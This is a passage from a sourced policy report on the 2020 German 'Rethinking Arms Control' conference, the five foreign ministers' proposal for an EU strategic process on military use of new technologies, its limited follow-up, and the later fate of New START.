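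An encouraging sign came in February 2021, when the United States and Russia extended New START, their treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, by five years. But by 2026 only a few arms control treaties with formal verification remained, according to *Virtual Book Launch* (2026), an announcement from CNTR, a German arms control research group. The group scheduled the launch of its study of verification "with and without treaties" for 5 November 2026, six years after Kütt and Graef's session. PRIF Blog's *Emerging Technologies* (2026) describes a workshop that the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt held that summer on how new technologies could help verification. The projects discussed there were still at an early stage.

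## The ministers' declaration and the change of aims since 2019

The foreign ministers who opened the main conference on 6 November made a joint proposal about the European Union. They could not promise restraint on behalf of the United States, Russia or China.

### Maas's speech

Maas (2020), in *Speech by Federal Foreign Minister Heiko Maas*, borrowed an image from the Prussian military theorist Carl von Clausewitz, who called war a chameleon because it keeps adapting to its circumstances. Maas wanted arms control to adapt in the same way. He saw two causes for the recent change in warfare. States were competing more openly, both the great powers and regional rivals in the Middle East and the Indo-Pacific, and this could lead to the biggest arms race since the Cold War. The second cause was new technology, where he named three dangers:

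- autonomous weapon systems that attack without human control
- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, which could paralyse a whole country
- new missiles, above all hypersonic ones, which leave leaders so little time that they may miscalculate.

He added that victims of cyberattacks struggle to identify their attackers and may start an unintended conflict by retaliating.

Most of Maas's requests to other governments concerned nuclear weapons. Most urgently, he asked the United States and Russia to extend New START, their 2010 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, which was due to expire three months later. The treaty capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and let each inspect the other's bases. Maas hoped an extension would lead to further cuts, including in shorter-range nuclear weapons, which New START did not limit.

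He also called on China to do more for arms control, transparency and risk reduction, but did not make the extension depend on it. At least two of the other four governments took similar positions outside the conference. The Swedish prime minister, Stefan Löfven, had called at the UN in September for an extension and for China to join talks on what would follow, TASS reported. The Czech government wanted a new agreement covering all categories of nuclear weapons and including China, because of the size of China's arsenal, according to the Czech Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Czech Republic Welcomes Resumption of the Nuclear Weapons Talks*.

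### The other speakers

The Foreign Office posted transcripts of the ministers' speeches on the conference website, according to Graef and Kütt, but searches found only Maas's. What the Czech, Finnish and Swedish ministers said is unknown.

A week before the conference, the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs told parliament in a letter, *Internationale Veiligheidsstrategie* (2020), that Stef Blok planned to speak about the effect of AI, cyber operations and quantum technology on arms control, and to ask governments to recommit themselves to existing disarmament treaties and export controls. The ministry added that the Dutch government considered existing international law sufficient for the time being. Blok later reported, in answers to parliamentary questions published as *Vragen van het lid Koopmans (VVD) aan de Minister van Buitenlandse Zaken* (Koopmans and Blok, 2021), that he had spoken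 about the challenges new technologies pose for arms control and why international agreements on them were desirable.

Blok was under some pressure at home because the Dutch parliament had passed a motion in April 2019 on new potential weapons of mass destruction. The motion, by Koopmans of the governing VVD party, asked the government to push for a treaty or other binding rules on such weapons. Much of the Dutch activity after the conference was a response to this motion.

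The only source for Izumi Nakamitsu's video message is UNODA's *High Representative’s video message to the ‘Capturing Technology. Rethinking Arms Control’* (2020), which gives its date but no transcript. The Council of the European Union's *Jahresbericht über den Stand der Umsetzung der Strategie der Europäischen Union* (2021) records that the EU's diplomatic service also took part. It lists the 2020 priorities of the EU's disarmament envoy as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the nuclear test ban, chemical weapons and a code of conduct on ballistic missiles. AI and cyber operations are not among them, possibly just because the document covers the EU's strategy on weapons of mass destruction.

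Alexey Arbatov, who headed a centre for international security at the Russian Academy of Sciences, warned that politicians may find they cannot control the new technologies being developed for warfare. Project Ploughshares reports this in one sentence, so it is unclear whether he meant weapons that escape their operators or an arms race that governments cannot stop. The second problem in its account is that more groups are acquiring and modifying the technology, at lower cost and with less expertise.

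Arbatov was a scholar, not a government representative. None of the known speakers represented the American, Russian or Chinese government.

### What the five ministers proposed

Searches did not find the text of the five-minister declaration either. Its content is known from Maas's speech, Blok's answers to parliament and the German government's disarmament report. These accounts differ on the purpose of the proposed EU strategic process.

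The fullest account is in the main text of the German government's report. According to it, the ministers wanted to strengthen the EU's role in shaping future arms control, and jointly proposed that the EU start a "strategic process" to ensure that armed forces use new technologies responsibly. Maas called this a first step. He thought the process could assess how EU policies on these technologies contribute to security, and he wanted Europeans to reach a common understanding of future conflict. Blok told parliament only that the ministers had argued for a "strategic EU process" on the subject.

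The introduction to the German report, however, describes a process for developing new arms control instruments, which is more ambitious. An army that tests its targeting software thoroughly and trains its operators well is using the technology responsibly, but this does not limit anyone else's weapons or make them easier to inspect. EU members could agree on responsible use among themselves, but they would need Russia, China and the United States for arms control, because EU members are not preparing to fight one another.

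None of these accounts mentions a deadline, a budget, an institution in charge or a ban on any weapon. The list of signatories is also short. EU foreign policy decisions generally need the agreement of all 27 members, and France, the EU's strongest military power since Britain left, did not sign. No reason has been made public.

### What became of the EU strategic process

In April 2021 the German government told parliament that Maas and his four colleagues had "initiated" the process. Its English summary, the German Federal Government's *Annual Disarmament Report 2020*, uses the same word. But the full report's chapter on the conference describes the ministers only as proposing it. Five ministers can't start an EU process by declaration, so "proposed" more accurately describes the events of 6 November.

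Some work did follow, including an informal meeting on the strategic process that the Netherlands and the EU's diplomatic service held on 25 February 2021, according to the Asser Institute's *Berenice Boutin speaks at EU Meeting on Military Use of New Technologies* (2021). Blok names Germany as co-organiser and describes a workshop on what military users of AI could learn from the debate about ethical civilian AI. Boulanin and colleagues had recommended much the same in their report for the German presidency.

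Boutin, a researcher at the international law institute, presented the results of an expert meeting that the Dutch government had convened five days after the conference. Blok told parliament the main conclusion was that existing international law applied fully to AI in weapons and was adequate for now, but that states might later have to reinterpret it, for instance through guiding principles. He said they should also consider the whole life of a technology, from development and production to spread and use. These conclusions gave the EU little reason to begin work on new law.

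Blok promised that the Netherlands and Germany would spend the following months exploring what more the EU could do. In October 2021 Ben Knapen, by then the Dutch foreign minister, still listed the EU strategic process among the international forums on the subject. Searches found no later meeting, report or EU decision under that name.

The ministers' ideas may have survived in the Strategic Compass, the EU's plan for its security and defence policy. Work on the Compass had begun before the conference, so it cannot have originated with those ideas. The German Federal Ministry of Defence (2021) counted the first common threat analysis for the Compass among the main achievements of Germany's presidency. The Council of the European Union (2021) asked for a draft by November 2021, and EU governments adopted the plan in March 2022, a month after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

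Both governments appear to have tried to influence the Strategic Compass. Blok told parliament that the Netherlands was working to have responsible use included, along with defence against the use of new technologies by terrorists and hostile states. In the German Federal Foreign Office's *Foreign Minister Heiko Maas on the adoption of the Annual Disarmament Report* (2021), Maas says that Germany had "provided input for a Strategic Compass", but does not say what the input was.

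A passage on technology in the Compass would not show that the five ministers had succeeded, because others were also contributing to the plan. The European Commission prepared a roadmap on critical defence technologies to feed into it. EU leaders had requested the roadmap in February 2021 to encourage research and reduce Europe's dependence on foreign suppliers, not to promote restraint. Only a draft or a negotiator's account could connect a particular passage to the ministers, and none has been found.

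According to Blok, the Dutch and German governments also urged NATO to include responsible use and the legal and ethical side of new technologies in its plans, and NATO then did so. NATO (2021) welcomed that both it and the EU had stepped up their work on military AI "in recent months". The timing is consistent with the conference or the declaration having had some influence, but the remark mentions neither, and many governments were interested in military AI by then.

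The best-documented effect is on a later Dutch conference. In March 2021 Blok planned to hold an international meeting that year and launch an initiative there on one or a few technologies, such as drone swarms and robotics. By October the date had moved to late 2022 and the subject had become military AI. In the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Internationale Veiligheidsstrategie* (2021), Knapen wrote that a Dutch initiative would have to build on the German "Rethinking Arms Control" conferences and the EU strategic process that followed them. The Netherlands and South Korea held the first global summit on responsible military AI in The Hague in February 2023. It produced a joint call to action and plans for a global commission on AI, according to EU Cyber Direct's *Governance of disruptive technologies for international peace and security*.

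Knapen's letter shows that Dutch officials had the German conferences in mind when they planned their own summit. The summit might have happened without those conferences, however, because the Dutch parliament had been asking for an initiative since April 2019.

### How the aims had changed since March 2019

Diplomats had been discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, so the German government gives the first conference too much credit when it says the event put new technologies and arms control on the international political agenda for the first time. But the claim does describe what the organisers wanted in 2019, when Maas also proposed worldwide rules or talks on four kinds of technology.

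In spring 2020 the German Federal Foreign Office still gave the second conference a worldwide aim, to advance international talks on effective arms control for new technologies. By November the organisers had added a focus on what the EU could do.

| Subject | March 2019 | November 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Put the subject on the international agenda | Discuss the effects of AI, hypersonic missiles and cyber operations, and what the EU can do |
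| Autonomous weapons | Maas wanted human control and, eventually, a worldwide ban | Maas cited the UN guiding principles and did not repeat the call for a ban |
| Missiles | Maas proposed an international dialogue | Maas presented the Missile Dialogue Initiative as a success |
| Cyberspace | Maas wanted universal norms of behaviour | Maas pointed to the EU's sanctions against attackers |
| Biotechnology | Maas wanted a permanent expert body | Maas did not mention it |
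| Joint declaration | Three ministers asked for analysis, dialogue and respect for existing law | Five ministers asked for an EU strategic process |

The aims changed partly because some of the earlier proposals had been carried out. The missile network existed, and the CCW expert group had adopted its principles. Germany also held the Council presidency, which made the EU an obvious place to start. Progress elsewhere was slow. Russia had boycotted the CCW expert group's September meeting, and the United States was about to leave the Treaty on Open Skies.

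EU members agreed on the sanctions among themselves, without waiting for the great powers, whereas universal norms for cyberspace need the consent of the governments that Germany suspected of breaking them. But sanctions punish an attack after it has happened and do not limit anyone's cyber weapons.

Germany kept its worldwide aims. In *Speech by Federal Foreign Minister Heiko Maas at the Geneva Conference*, Maas (2021) called rethinking arms control a "third big task", after nuclear disarmament and stopping the spread of weapons. He wanted rules based on international law and multilateral cooperation. He also wanted an update of the Biological Weapons Convention, which his November speech had not mentioned. The German Federal Government (2024) was still seeking universal agreements on the military use of weapons with autonomous functions. The European process added to these efforts, and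 Maas had introduced it as a first step towards worldwide rules.

Nuclear weapons were also already a concern in 2019. At that year's conference, Maas announced that Germany would raise nuclear non-proliferation in the UN Security Council the following month, as Jaura reported.

### Can Europe lead without the great powers?

Maas argued that Europe "must lead by example". He said the EU and its members could use their armed forces, industry and long experience of regulation to shape norms and standards for the military use of new technologies.

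Project Ploughshares was less confident. It thought the conference revealed a "chasm" between the European countries and Russia, China and, to an extent, the United States. It welcomed Maas's wish to adapt arms control, but thought this would also need the major powers' support, which seemed to be lacking in the short term. The German arms control researcher Oliver Meier described the same problem that month in *Yes, we can?* (Meier 2020), writing that for four years Europeans had watched Russia and the United States turn away from arms control, or even against it.

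Events soon after the conference supported this view. The United States left the Treaty on Open Skies on 22 November 2020, despite repeated appeals from Maas and other European ministers. In January 2021 Russia announced that it would also begin to leave.

Even so, Project Ploughshares wanted middle powers to act, and criticised Canada for being quiet in the talks on autonomous weapons. It cites Jonathan Paquin of Laval University, who counts Canada among the countries that cannot shape the international system but can influence it by working in small groups. Canada did this in the campaign to ban landmines.

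The treaty on cluster munitions, which are bombs and shells that scatter many smaller explosives, shows that a group of willing states can use this method to create a widely accepted rule without the great powers, but that the rule does not bind the armies with the most weapons. By the end of 2020 the treaty had 109 member states, according to the Bundesregierung, but Brazil, China, India, Pakistan, Russia and the United States, which make these weapons or hold large stocks of them, had not joined.

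Koopmans raised a related objection in the Dutch parliament. He asked whether rules should cover only what "we" may do offensively, or above all how to stop others from using new weapons against "us". An EU standard for its own forces would address only the first concern. Blok replied that the Netherlands would also preserve its technological lead and prepare to defend itself against new weapons. He saw no single solution and listed possible measures, including research guidelines, export controls and production bans.

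Leading by example could still be worthwhile for Europeans. Common rules would help their armies work together and give diplomats a tested proposal to take to talks in Geneva or New York. But in 2020 the idea that Europe's example would influence the United States, Russia and China was only a hope, and the EU strategic process never produced a standard for them to copy.

### After 2020

The German government planned to continue the series in 2021, with particular attention to what new technologies mean for nuclear weapons. A later conference in the series, "Artificial Intelligence and Weapons of Mass Destruction", took up this subject. According to IFSH, about 190 experts met in Berlin for a day to discuss how AI affects the development and regulation of biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. IFSH's account is undated but refers to political declarations on the responsible use of AI, so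 the conference probably took place in 2023 or later.

Anja Dahlmann, by then head of IFSH's Berlin office, moderated the discussion on nuclear weapons. She thought AI could help with military decisions and with verifying disarmament. But it also speeds up warfare and may leave people less able to step in when something goes wrong, which makes escalation more likely. She saw the political declarations as a beginning that needed further work.

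The United States and Russia extended New START by five years on 3 February 2021, as Maas had asked, two days before it would have expired. The German government says it had lobbied for this in both capitals throughout 2020, but the decisive change was President Joe Biden taking office, having promised an extension during his campaign. Maas told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that the importance of the extension could "hardly be overstated". Blok (2021), in *Speech by Stef Blok, Minister of Foreign Affairs*, hoped it would be the start of further steps in arms control.

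The further cuts Maas had hoped for did not follow. Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, and refused to allow inspections. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor. China has never accepted a cap on its nuclear arsenal.
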